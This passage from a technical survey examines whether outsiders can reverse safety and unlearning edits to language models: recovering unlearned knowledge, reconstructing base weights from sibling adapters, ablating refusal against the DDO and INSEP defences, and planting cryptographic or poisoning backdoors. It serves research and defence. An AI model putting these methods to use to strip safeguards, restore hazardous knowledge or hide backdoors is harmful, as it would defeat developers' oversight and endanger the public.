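Jiang and colleagues attribute the decline to entanglement, the increasing overlap between entries belonging to different edits. In the MEMIT case, the edited model had also moved very far from the original. Even deleting all the dominant components restored only 63% of the targeted answers, so the target set for the gates was itself poor.

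The method also requires more knowledge than bottom-rank reversal. The outsider must know which facts and layers the edits changed, and any mistake in identifying them carries over to the reversal. Jiang and colleagues leave detection to other work.

### A blind test on an unlearning edit

The closest test of the whole question on something like a safety edit concerns LUNAR, which Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, designed to make a model say that it can't answer questions about chosen material. The developer needs two sets of prompts. One covers the material to forget, and the other contains requests that the model already declines, either because they are harmful or because they ask about things that don't exist. The difference between the average activations is the redirection vector:

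$$r=\text{average over declined prompts}-\text{average over prompts to forget}$$

Training then changes one down-projection matrix so that its output shifts by $r$ for text the model should forget and stays the same for text it should retain. Everything after that layer is unchanged and produces its usual "I cannot determine" answer.

The resulting update closely resembles a ROME edit. Shen and colleagues show that the best matrix has an exact formula. Ignoring a small stabilizing term, it works out as

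$$W'=W+r\,(C^{-1}s)^{T}$$

where $s$ is the sum of the inputs for the text to forget, and $C$ is the same kind of matrix as in ROME, computed from both sets of text. The update again has rank one, with a column that shifts the output and a row that picks out the relevant inputs. In practice the developer reaches the solution by gradual training, so the rank is only approximately one.

Shen and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knows the edited layers and the exact vector $r$ could undo the edit by subtracting $r$ from the activations. After the subtraction, the answers from Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B had no words in common with the correct ones, and the overlap score for Qwen2-7B was 0.16 out of 1. They suggest that a broad region of activations leads to a refusal, while a correct answer requires a precise activation. Training also never reaches its target exactly, so subtracting the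 intended shift doesn't restore the original activations.

A short independent project later got a different result on Llama-2-7B. After LUNAR was used to make the model forget a set of fictitious legal contracts, it answered about 5% of questions about them correctly. The tester had both the original and the edited weights, computed the SVD of their difference, found that it was close to rank one, and restored all the answers by removing that change. Two differences help explain the earlier failure. Shen and colleagues had redirected several layers, and they subtracted the shift that training aimed for, whereas the weight difference contains the shift that training actually produced.

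The project then repeated the test without using the original weights or the location of the edit. At each of the 32 layers, the tester compared the average activation for contract questions the model declined with the average for other questions it answered. The difference was by far the largest at layer 22, the layer LUNAR had changed. The direction of this difference had a cosine similarity of 0.988 to the true direction of the edit. Correcting the activations along this direction restored 45% of the answers.

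The outsider's method located the edit and recovered its direction almost perfectly, yet more than half the answers stayed wrong. The project didn't establish why, but there are several likely reasons. The most basic is that knowing the direction isn't enough to work out how far the edit moved each activation. Suppose the activation for one contract question originally measured 2 along this direction and the edit raised it to 12. Someone with both sets of weights can compute the shift of 10 and subtract it, but someone with only the edited model sees just the 12. Removing all of it gives 0 and removing half gives 6, when the correct value is 2. The right correction also differs from question to question.

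The small error in the direction matters too. A cosine of 0.988 corresponds to an angle of about 9 degrees, so even an outsider who knew that the shift had size 10 would be left with an error of about 1.5 after subtracting it along the estimated direction. If correct answers need precise activations, as Shen and colleagues suggest, this error could make some answers wrong. The estimate may also include ordinary differences between contract questions and other questions, and removing those would delete information the model needs.

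The test was not fully blind, because the tester knew which questions the model was supposed to have forgotten. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) investigates whether an outsider can discover such questions from the outputs of models edited with LUNAR and other methods. An outsider looking for a safety edit could guess likely topics, but the contrast would then pick up the model's ordinary refusals along with the edit. Contract questions don't have this problem, since the model would not otherwise decline them.

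The tester also had an advantage in choosing the size of the correction. Some settings produced garbled text and others produced fluent but wrong answers, and the tester could compare the results with the true contract details. An outsider looking for unknown information can't make this comparison, so, as with $k$, they would find it harder to recognize the best setting.

The experiment covers one model, one edited layer and synthetic contracts, which the model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning. Knowledge from ordinary pretraining may be more widely spread and harder to restore. A developer could also redirect several layers, which the experiment didn't test. In the experiment, further training could bring back many of the answers without undoing the edit.

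### Other unlearned models

A second independent project applied related tests to six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with hazardous biology knowledge unlearned by a different method. It first checked whether the models still had the knowledge and were merely refusing to share it. The tester could find a direction that cleanly controlled refusal in only one model, made with a variant of RMU. Ablating that direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but accuracy on the biology questions didn't improve, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. In that model, unlearning and refusal evidently work through separate mechanisms.

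The project then removed a direction specific to the unlearned topic. It found this direction by comparing the activations of the original and unlearned models on the same prompts. The original model answered 73.2% of the questions correctly. The table lists the four methods for which accuracy improved.

| Unlearning method | Accuracy before | Best accuracy after | Share of the lost accuracy regained |
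|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% |
| RMU variant (ILU-RMU) | 34.3% | 57.9% | 61% |
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 64% |
| Training towards "I don't know" (IDK-AP) | 34.9% | 42.1% | 19% |

This test required the original model, so it shows that the knowledge was still present, not that an outsider could have reached it. It also complicates any comparison with LUNAR. The "I don't know" method has much the same aim as LUNAR, but removing one direction regained little, presumably because its training doesn't confine the change to a single matrix. An edit's effect on the model's answers is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone can reverse it.

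Accuracy on multiple-choice questions also exaggerates the recovery. The NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, even when its score had more than doubled. The tester read a sample of the two RMU models' explanations for answers that had changed, and only 40% to 47% supported the correct choice. Some of the rest contradicted the chosen answer, though the same problem occurred on questions these models had answered correctly all along.

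### How far fact edits resemble safety edits

The formulas for ROME and LUNAR are similar, which is the best reason to expect results on factual edits to carry over to safety edits. A developer who suppresses a topic with one strong update to one matrix makes an edit with the same structure as a planted fact. Bottom-rank reversal might work on it, but neither Youssef and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tried their methods on unlearning or refusal.

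Reading the edit would be harder. EditScope works because a fact edit pushes the model towards one particular answer, and that answer reveals much of what the editor did. LUNAR pushes every forgotten question towards the same kind of refusal. If EditScope could read a LUNAR matrix at all, it would probably return something like "I cannot", which doesn't identify the forgotten topic. That information is in the row of the update, which picks out the inputs, and EditScope wasn't trained to report it.

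Many safety edits also lack the structure that makes fact edits removable. The full-weight safety updates that Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured were spread across more than a handful of components. ROSI, an edit that strengthens refusal, may change each of its many matrices only slightly, and where it is weaker than the spectral threshold, the matrix may have no top component that resembles the edit. AlphaEdit shows that reversal can sometimes succeed without this structure, but only after deleting hundreds or thousands of components.

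Reversing a safety edit is also harder to check than reversing a factual one. Anyone can confirm that the Hellenic Army has its headquarters in Athens, but someone trying to recover suppressed knowledge about pathogens may be unable to tell a restored answer from a plausible invention. Reversing a refusal edit means restoring a pattern of behavior rather than a fact, since the original model refused some harmful requests and answered others. If the model answers more requests after the top components are removed, the outsider can't tell whether the reversal stopped short of that exact pattern or went past it.

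## Can several models from one base reveal the original weights?

An outsider with one edited model can find an edit's direction but not know how far it moved the weights. Comparing several models from the same base, each with a different low-rank update, can reveal that distance. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues used this approach to recover the original weights of a seven-billion-parameter language model almost exactly, without using the original checkpoint or running the models.

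### How many siblings are enough?

With a single matrix $W'=W+M$, where $M$ has rank $r$, subtracting any rank-$r$ matrix gives a possible original, as in the toy example. A second sibling eliminates most of these candidates, because the same original now has to explain both models. But some wrong ones survive. If the siblings are $W+u_1v_1^T$ and $W+u_2v_2^T$, then $W+u_1v_2^T$ explains both of them:

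$$\begin{aligned}W+u_1v_1^T&=(W+u_1v_2^T)+u_1(v_1-v_2)^T\\ W+u_2v_2^T&=(W+u_1v_2^T)+(u_2-u_1)v_2^T\end{aligned}$$

In each line, the last term has rank one, like a true update. The same construction works with any multiple of $u_1v_2^T$, so there are infinitely many wrong answers.

A third sibling rules out every wrong base if the updates are different enough. The following derivation covers updates of any rank $r$. Let $U_i$ be the set of outputs that the update $M_i$ can produce, which is an $r$-dimensional space. The argument needs two conditions:

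- $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$ are independent, meaning that together they span $3r$ dimensions.
- The row spaces of any two updates have only the zero vector in common.

Now suppose a base $W+E$ also fits, so that every $M_i-E$ has rank at most $r$. Under the two conditions, $M_1-M_2$ has rank $2r$. It also equals $(M_1-E)-(M_2-E)$, and two matrices of rank at most $r$ can have a difference of rank $2r$ only if all their outputs lie in $U_1+U_2$. The outputs of $E$ must therefore lie there too. The same reasoning for the other pairs shows that they also lie in $U_1+U_3$ and $U_2+U_3$. The only vector in all three spaces is zero, so $E=0$ and the original is unique.

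In a matrix 4,096 wide, three updates can meet these conditions if each has rank at most 1,365. But a developer could easily break the conditions by using the same safety edit in every sibling. Suppose each update is $C+N_i$, where $C$ is a safety edit shared by all the siblings and $N_i$ is specific to one. The base $W+C$ then fits every sibling perfectly, and the outsider would recover a model that still has the safety edit. This would happen if a developer first strengthened refusals and then made coding and medical versions of the result.

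Outsiders also can't determine the original weights from one edit released at several strengths. Suppose the siblings differ only in what multiple of the same rank-one matrix $\hat s\bar w^T$ was added to a given weight matrix, as ROSI would do. Subtracting two siblings reveals $\hat s\bar w^T$ up to scale, but the original could still be either sibling's weight matrix plus any multiple of $\hat s\bar w^T$.

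### Spectral DeTuning

The method that Horwitz and colleagues developed, Spectral DeTuning, looks for one shared matrix and a separate low-rank update for each of $n$ siblings. Together these should match the published weights as closely as possible:

$$\min_{W,\,M_1,\dots,M_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert W'_i-(W+M_i)\rVert^2\qquad\text{with each }M_i\text{ of rank at most }r$$

Solving for everything at once is hard, but finding the updates is easy if $W$ is known, and vice versa. The method takes the average of the siblings as its first guess for $W$ and then alternates between two steps:

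1. Subtract the current guess from each sibling, compute the SVD of the difference, and keep the $r$ strongest pieces as the estimate of that sibling's update.
2. Subtract each estimated update from its sibling and average the results to get a better guess for $W$.

The first guess contains an equal share of every update. With five siblings, subtracting the guess from one sibling's weights leaves 80% of that sibling's update minus 20% of each of the others. The strongest components of the difference therefore come mostly from that sibling's update, and each round improves the separation. With two siblings, the difference is half of one update minus half of the other, so the SVD cannot separate them.

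At high ranks, the basic procedure can converge slowly or inaccurately. Horwitz and colleagues therefore start with updates of very low rank and raise the rank limit whenever progress stalls, so the method finds the strongest directions first. In their test on the image generator Stable Diffusion, more than 95% of the matrices reached a mean squared error below $10^{-16}$ with this schedule, versus less than 40% without it.

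The outsider can work out the ranks from the differences between siblings. For example, if the differences between three siblings have ranks 40, 72 and 96, the smallest ranks whose pairwise sums reach these values are 8, 32 and 64. Horwitz and colleagues tried this approach on hundreds of combinations, and it found the right ranks every time.

Comparing siblings also helps detect and locate edits. Layers that no update touched are identical in all the siblings, so differences show where the developer made changes. The comparison can also expose a model built on a different base. When Horwitz and colleagues added a model based on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a group based on version 1.5, its difference from each of the others had full rank. Origin Tracer, a tool mentioned in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026), compares two models to infer whether one is a LoRA fine-tune of the other.

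An outsider can also judge whether the recovery worked by measuring the remaining mismatch between the siblings and their reconstructions. In the Stable Diffusion test, this mismatch correlated with the true error at 0.994. Someone deleting singular components from a single model has no comparable way to judge how many to remove. The check would miss an edit common to all the siblings, because a base that includes the edit leaves no mismatch.

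### Results on three models

To test the method, Horwitz and colleagues built a benchmark called LoWRA Bench. It has four sets of 15 LoRA models, based on three originals:

- a Vision Transformer, which classifies images, fine-tuned for 15 different visual tasks;
- Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 15 adapters that users had published on an online marketplace;
- the language model Mistral-7B, with one set trained on example conversations and another trained on preferences between answers.

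They repeated each test ten times with randomly chosen siblings. The table converts their results into the typical error in a single weight.

| Original model | Rank of updates | Siblings used | Error of one sibling | Error of their average | Error after Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 16 | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion | 32 | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
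| Mistral, conversations | 64 | 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral, preferences | 64 | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

These figures average the logarithm of each matrix's error, so a few badly recovered matrices hardly affect them. In one Stable Diffusion example, the ordinary mean squared error was only about 45 times lower than with simple averaging, because a small number of matrices had converged badly.

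The recovered models also behaved like the originals. For Stable Diffusion, a measure of visual difference from the original model's images was 0.51 for a single sibling and 0.009 for the recovered model. The recovered Mistral models wrote answers very close to the original's. In one published example, a preference-trained model was asked about pearls and described how they form inside a mollusc, while the recovered model repeated the original's passage about the history of pearls word for word.

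The preference result comes closest to undoing a safety edit. However, the training data covered general answer quality, and Horwitz and colleagues didn't measure whether the recovered model complied with more harmful requests. It is also unclear which training they undid. They describe each preference-trained model as a continuation of a conversation-trained one, yet in the table the preference-trained models are about four times closer to the original. In the benchmark, these models may combine the base with only the preference adapter, leaving out the earlier conversation training.

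The method used 5 to 12 siblings, although three are enough in theory. The derivation shows that the solution is unique, but an algorithm can still fail to find it. For the preference-trained Mistral models, the method needed eight siblings before the recovered model's answers matched the original's. Horwitz and colleagues expect later methods to need fewer.

### Similar updates and higher ranks

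Recovery is harder when the siblings' updates are similar. If the updates were unrelated, averaging $n$ siblings would divide the mean squared error by about $n$. Averaging the 12 conversation-trained Mistral models divided it by only about four, which implies an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.17 between their updates. Each of these models had trained on a random 80% of the same dataset. Averaging the eight preference-trained models divided the error by seven, which implies a similarity of only about 0.02. The greater similarity in the first group may explain why it needed more siblings, but it didn't prevent recovery.

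The similarity between adapters varies greatly from one collection to another. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.424 among adapters trained on the same model and task with different random seeds. *Mostly Reading* (2026) reports an average of 0.0066 among 150 adapters, each trained on a different document. Several versions of one safety edit would probably resemble the first group.

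Even adapters for different tasks can share directions. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari et al., 2025) analysed 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B and found that 16 or fewer directions per layer held most of the information. The derivation requires three rank-16 updates to have 48 independent output directions between them. If nearly all of each update lay in the same 16, the outsider would have to rely on the small remainder. Kaushik and colleagues didn't try to recover the base model, so it is unknown how much this overlap would matter in practice.

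Recovery also gets worse at higher ranks. With five Vision Transformer siblings, Horwitz and colleagues recovered the original weights well when the updates had rank 8, 12 or 16. At rank 32 the typical error was about 4 × 10⁻³, hardly better than with a single sibling. A second set of runs reached an error of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ at rank 32. The paper labels both sets as using five siblings, but the second probably used more. Mixed ranks were less of a problem. With six Stable Diffusion siblings of rank 8 to 100, the visual difference between the recovered model's images and the original's was 0.07.

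### Rounding and full fine-tuning

The tiny errors in the table also depend on storing the weights precisely. Many models use the bfloat16 number format. *The Path Not Taken* explains that this format has coarser steps for larger weights. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart. The preference adapters changed a typical weight by only 0.00001, so rounding to bfloat16 would erase most of their changes to weights near 0.01. An error of 9 × 10⁻¹² would be impossible after such rounding, so the benchmark must have kept the merged weights in a finer format.

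Rounding adds a small, full-rank error to each sibling, and the low-rank method can't remove it. An outsider may still be able to recover the original weights. If the original was in bfloat16, an outsider who estimated a weight to within half the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values could round the estimate to the exact value. And wherever an update was too small to change the rounded weight, the sibling still has the original weight. Coarser formats, such as four bits per weight, would obscure the original more, but they would also erase more of the developer's edit. Horwitz and colleagues didn't report tests on rounded or quantized siblings.

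They also left fully fine-tuned siblings to future work, calling this probably the hardest case. The low-rank assumption fails for the nearly full-rank updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured, but those updates left many weights unchanged, which suggests comparing siblings weight by weight. If most siblings have the same value for a weight, that value is probably the original.

The main obstacle is that different training runs tend to change the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained one model twice on the same preference data with different random seeds. Each run changed 37% of the weights, and about 22% changed in both runs, compared with 13% if the changes had been independent. Finding the values that models from the same base share might therefore recover much of the original, but probably not all of it. This method would be of little use after ordinary supervised training,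 which leaves few weights unchanged.

### Possible defences

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, but suggested changing the training so that recovery would require an impractical number of siblings. The derivation points to a way of doing this. If the developer used the same fixed $A$ in every sibling's LoRA update and trained only $B_i$, then for any matrix $C$ of the right shape,

$$W+B_iA=(W+CA)+(B_i-C)A$$

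Every $W+CA$ is therefore a possible original, and more siblings of this kind can't narrow the choice. The outsider could still learn the input directions in $A$ and how the original handled inputs perpendicular to them. This follows from the algebra, but nobody has shown that it works as a defence on a real model. It would also protect only the exact weights, so an outsider might still restore the original behaviour in some other way.

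Another option is to disguise the relationship between siblings. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) describes two methods, PaRaMS and Merge-Lock, that transform a model's weights without changing its outputs, in order to stop people from combining models without permission. If each sibling had a different secret transformation, subtracting one from another would no longer cancel the original weights.

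*On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) presents an attack on such protections. The base weights are typically 100 to 1,000 times larger than the fine-tuning update, so the protected matrix is almost the same as a transformed copy of the base. The attacker finds the transformation that best maps the public base to the protected matrix, then reverses it. If the original is secret, an outsider has no public base to match, but could try matching the models derived from it to one another. A matching error that is small relative to the base could still be larger than the updates. The paper didn't test this case.

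### Have developers released vulnerable models?

The attack matters only if the original model is secret and the developer has published several models made from it by separate low-rank updates. All three original models in the benchmark were already public, which is how Horwitz and colleagues could check their results. Most adapters on model-sharing sites also come from public models, since users can only fine-tune a model they can download.

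Horwitz and colleagues knew of no such model family in 2024, and the later papers on adapters and model merging don't identify one either. The models in the main comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues differ from such a family because their developers used full fine-tuning and the checkpoints from before that training were public.

A developer could still create the pattern by accident. Suppose a company keeps its original checkpoint secret and publishes a model with a low-rank safety edit. It later finds a weakness, trains a new edit from the same checkpoint and publishes the corrected version. Each correction gives outsiders another model derived from that checkpoint, and anyone who downloaded the earlier versions still has them.

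## Can a developer hide an edit or make it hard to undo?

Most of the edits described so far came from developers who didn't try to protect them. A developer who wants to protect an edit might try to keep outsiders from noticing it, keep them from finding the changed weights, or make the edit hard to remove. Achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a developer can announce an edit and still make it hard to remove, and a routine attack on the model's refusals might remove an edit that nobody can detect.

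### A decoy for the refusal direction

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), which Muhamed and colleagues published in September 2026, offers the closest test of a localized safety edit against attackers who know how the edit works. These attackers can run the released model, record and change its activations, and edit its weights, but they lack the original checkpoint and don't retrain the model.

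DDO leaves the model's own refusal mechanism in place and corrupts the harmful-minus-harmless difference from which refusal ablation estimates its direction. In most current models, each MLP neuron reads the activation through two rows of weights, a gate row and an up row, and writes its output through one column of the down-projection matrix. DDO takes a neuron that contributes little, points both rows along the refusal direction $\hat r$, and replaces the column with a decoy direction $u$ perpendicular to $\hat r$. If the neuron's input has a component $a$ along $\hat r$, the neuron writes

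$$\frac{s\,\beta a^2}{1+e^{-\beta a}}\;u$$

where $\beta$ and $s$ set the strength. The output is close to zero when $a$ is small or strongly negative, as it tends to be for harmless requests. When $a$ is large, it grows with the square of $a$, so harmful requests push the activation far along $u$.

Suppose the harmful and harmless averages now differ by 1 along $\hat r$ and by 10 along $u$. The attacker's estimated direction then has a cosine of about 0.1 with $\hat r$, so removing it from an activation that contains refusal but no decoy leaves 99% of the refusal component.

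A more thorough attacker can collect many harmful-minus-harmless differences as the columns of a matrix and remove its $k$ strongest singular directions. Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the refusal signal such an attacker can hit. They split the matrix into a decoy part and a remainder. Let $\sigma_k$ be the $k$-th singular value of the decoy part, $\rho$ the largest singular value of the remainder, and $\rho_R$ the largest singular value of the remainder's refusal component. If the decoys are perpendicular to refusal and $\sigma_k$ is greater than $\rho$, then

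$$\text{overlap}\le\frac{\rho_R}{\sigma_k-\rho}$$

The overlap is 0 if the removed directions are perpendicular to the true refusal directions and 1 if they share a direction. The attacker mostly misses the refusal directions as long as the weakest decoy among the top $k$ is much stronger than everything else in the matrix. With $\sigma_k=12$, $\rho=2$ and $\rho_R=1$, the overlap is at most 0.1.

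The bound only covers attackers who remove no more directions than there are strong decoys. With one decoy neuron per layer, the two largest singular values of the decoy part were 158.8 and 0.17, so the bound is unlikely to cover an attacker who removes two directions. Using four neurons that read slightly different directions changed these values to 82.6 and 5.59. For a fixed total strength $B$, the $k$-th strongest decoy can be no stronger than $B/\sqrt k$, so adding protection against attacks that remove more directions weakens protection against attacks that remove only one.

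A small overlap also doesn't guarantee that the model keeps refusing. In the example above, removing the estimated direction deletes the whole difference between the two averages, including the refusal part. Refusal probably survives only if later layers write it again after the ablation has removed the decoy. This would explain why, in models whose refusal depends on a few layers, DDO works best with the decoys at or before those layers.

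### How well the decoy works

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Muhamed and colleagues changed one neuron in each of layers 6 to 14. After refusal ablation, the model complied with 1.8% of harmful requests, compared with 85.1% without the defence. Accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 68.1% to 66.8%, and full compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 94.8% to 91.6%. Ablation succeeded less than 10% of the time on each of the 13 models they defended. The decoys have to be trained against a simulated attack to work this well, since random decoys lowered the success rate on Llama-3 only to 72.3%.

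Attackers can't fix the estimate by collecting more data, because the decoy shifts the average they are estimating and a larger sample only measures the shifted average more precisely. When Muhamed and colleagues varied the number of prompts of each kind from 32 to 1,024, the attack's success rate stayed between 6% and 12%.

Repeating the estimate works much better. The attacker removes one direction, measures the harmful-minus-harmless difference again with the ablation in place, removes the new direction as well, and continues for up to eight rounds. Muhamed and colleagues ran this attack on a version of DDO with eight groups of decoy neurons, each reading a different direction:

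| Round | Undefended: harmful requests answered | DDO: harmful requests answered | DDO: conversation quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0% | 7.96 |
| 2 | 64% | 10% | 7.36 |
| 3 | 47% | 28% | 7.09 |
| 4 | 34% | 29% | 6.98 |
| 5 | 63% | 65% | 6.17 |
| 8 | 59% | 53% | 5.82 |

An attacker can stop at the best round, so the fair comparison is 65% with the defence against 73% without it. DDO's main effect here is that the attacker needs five rounds of about two minutes each instead of one, and ends up with a noticeably worse model. The undefended model still scored 7.47 for quality after the one round needed to break it.

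Removing many directions at once can also work. Against the version with one decoy neuron per layer, removing 16 directions raised success to 39%, and removing 32 raised it to 79%, almost the same as for the undefended model. In a separate run, also with one decoy neuron per layer, removing 16 directions gave only 5% success, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on how the decoys were trained.

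### Looking for the edited neurons

Someone who found the decoy neurons could switch them off and then ablate refusal as usual. Muhamed and colleagues tried three ways of finding them in Llama-3. For each, they ranked the neurons in the edited layers by one measure, switched off the top 1 to 32 in each layer, and then ablated refusal.

| Neurons ranked by | Harmful requests answered after ablation |
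|---|---|
| Alignment of the gate row with the estimated refusal direction | 12–17% |
| Cosine measure on the gate and up rows | 12–17% |
| Length of the output column | 4–7% |
| No defence, for comparison | 80% |

Without any search, the same ablation succeeded about 4% to 8% of the time, so the better searches recovered a little of the success rate that the defence had removed. Muhamed and colleagues say the results were poor because the decoy also disrupts the search. The edited gate rows point along the true refusal direction, but the attacker looks for rows that point along the corrupted estimate, which is almost perpendicular to it.

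Their measurements on other models are less reassuring. Across five layers of Qwen3, Mistral and Yi, the edited neuron ranked first by gate alignment in four and fourth in the other. In the deepest edited layer of Yi, its score was about five times the runner-up's. An outsider wouldn't know which layers to examine, but within a layer the ranking narrowed thousands of neurons to a handful.

The Llama-3 results are also hard to interpret, because Muhamed and colleagues don't report how often the searches found the right neurons. Switching off a decoy neuron removes its decoy, and the developer had chosen neurons that mattered little. So if a search had found them all, switching them off and running a fresh ablation should have worked nearly as well as ablating the undefended model. The searches may have missed most of the neurons, or the ablation may have used a direction estimated while the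 decoys were still active. The cosine search result is especially puzzling because the gate and up rows of an edited neuron point in exactly the same direction in this version of Llama-3. Any search that compared the two rows should have ranked the edited neurons first.

Muhamed and colleagues describe another search, which they didn't run, that compares the lengths of the two rows. With their standard settings, the gate row is typically three to six times as long as the up row, which would stand out among roughly 12,000 neurons. They show how a developer could disguise both the lengths and the matching directions, but they didn't use this disguise in any of the models they tested. They also didn't test a search that combines several measures. In their experiments, three simple searches gained little on one model, which is weak evidence that the neurons are well hidden.

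### Removing the difference instead of disguising it

DDO adds a large misleading difference between harmful and harmless requests. INSEP, from Brugere and colleagues, makes the real difference smaller. It trains a rank-32 adapter on the attention-output and down-projection matrices to reduce

$$d=\frac{(m_{\text{harmful}}-m_{\text{harmless}})^2}{v_{\text{harmful}}+v_{\text{harmless}}}$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the activations' positions along the direction an attacker would estimate. At each step, the procedure picks the prompts that are currently easiest to tell apart and trains on those. Other terms in the training objective keep the model's original refusals and its answers to harmless requests.

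The model must still recognize harmful requests to refuse them. Before training, the estimated refusal direction at layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997. After training, its AUC was 0.488, no better than guessing, but the best linear classifier still reached 0.999. An attacker could therefore ablate the classifier's direction instead. When Brugere and colleagues tried this, they measured a harm score of 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.395 for the undefended model. They conclude that the classifier detects what a prompt is about, which is separate from the model's decision to refuse.

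They then defended eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and ran five attacks on each. These are the average harm scores:

| Attack | Undefended | INSEP |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusal direction | 0.455 | 0.080 |
| Removing it and adding an offset | 0.462 | 0.104 |
| Removing several local directions | 0.418 | 0.113 |
| Heretic, a public tool that searches for the best ablation | 0.820 | 0.081 |
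| Starting the model's answer with words of agreement | 0.339 | 0.036 |

Brugere and colleagues also scored six earlier defences on a combination of low harm, answer quality and retained knowledge. The combined score matters because some defences achieved low harm by producing gibberish or refusing nearly everything. INSEP had the highest combined score, averaged over the attacks, on all eight models. Against the strongest attack on each model, it came first on seven and narrowly second on Mistral-7B.

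The adapter protects mainly what its training covered. The standard version reduces the difference only at the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3.2-1B, the worst-case harm rose to 0.328 when attackers could choose among the last five tokens. Training on all five positions reduced it to 0.133. The tests also leave out the repeated re-estimation that was effective against DDO. Neither defence is designed to withstand retraining. In a side test of INSEP, 100 steps of training on harmful examples brought harm to 0.717, close to the undefended model's 0.727.

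Brugere and colleagues measured whether attacks succeed but didn't test whether an outsider can detect the adapter. Its effect on the activations might reveal it. In Llama-3.2-1B, the gap between activations for harmful and harmless requests fell from 5.4 times their spread to about 0.1 times. Google's scanner for missing safety training uses a similar ratio and rates a model critical below 2.0. If other layers changed as much, the scanner would report missing safety training in a model that plainly refuses harmful requests, which would suggest that someone had protected the model against ablation. DDO could instead leave an abnormally large separation in a direction that has little to do with refusal. Both predictions still need testing.

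### What cryptography can hide

A developer can try to evade a particular detector, as attackers did when they trained against Khilar's trigger-reading statistic. Cryptographers go further and prove that no efficient detector can exist. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key, which lets the company change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

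One method of planting a backdoor works for any model. The developer adds a component to the network that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, and takes over the output if it does. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. But the method doesn't hide the signature check, so someone who inspects the weights might notice it.

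Another construction withstands inspection of all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with a single hidden layer of cosines:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

Honest training draws the vectors $g_i$ at random and fits only the output weights $w_i$. The dishonest company instead draws vectors whose dot product with a secret vector $k$ is always close to a half-integer, such as 1/2 or 3/2. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which flips the sign of every term in the sum and so reverses the answer.

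The vectors look like ordinary random ones to anyone who doesn't know $k$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling the two apart would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard and already use as a basis for encryption. Tests based on singular values also fail, because the pattern lies in the fine spacing of the values along $k$ and doesn't make the vectors unusually large in that direction. The researchers prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, a common type of artificial neuron, assuming that finding a sparse signal in random data is hard.

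Later work extends to more kinds of network. According to Khilar, Choudhary and colleagues hid backdoors in the parameters of pretrained image models, and Bogdanov and colleagues hid them in a class of deep feedforward networks so well that even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal them. Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic operations directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network used for language models. They claim that outsiders can't trigger the behaviour, which is weaker than claiming that outsiders can't detect it. None of these results shows that an edit to an ordinary trained language model can be undetectable.

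Safety edits are also harder to conceal than the backdoors, because they have to change the model's answers to requests that anyone can think of, whereas a backdoor changes its behaviour only on inputs that require a secret key. Someone with the original model could discover the edit by asking both models about explosives. Without the original, the edit could still be undetectable in the more limited sense that nobody could tell whether the refusals came from ordinary chat training or from a later change.

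To prove that an edit is undetectable, a developer would have to specify what unedited models look like. Goldwasser and colleagues can do this for their cosine network because honest training draws its hidden weights from a known distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of a trained language model's weights, so a developer can't yet give such a proof for a language model.

### Behaviour installed by training

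The cryptographic constructions for hiding a backdoor require an attacker who chooses the weights or the random numbers used in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this kind of secrecy is impossible when the attacker can influence the model only through the labels of its training examples.

Suppose an attacker wants a model to show a hidden behaviour only on inputs that satisfy a secret rule. The attacker labels examples according to the rule and trains the model on them. The attack works if the model also follows the rule on new inputs, which means it has learned the rule from the examples. Anyone else with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that follows the rule about as well. So if a rule is too hard for outsiders to learn from such examples, the attacker can't install it this way either.

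Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results, and divided by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

| Rule | Attacker's model follows it on new lists | Defender's model reconstructs it | Attacker's model on its training lists |
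|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

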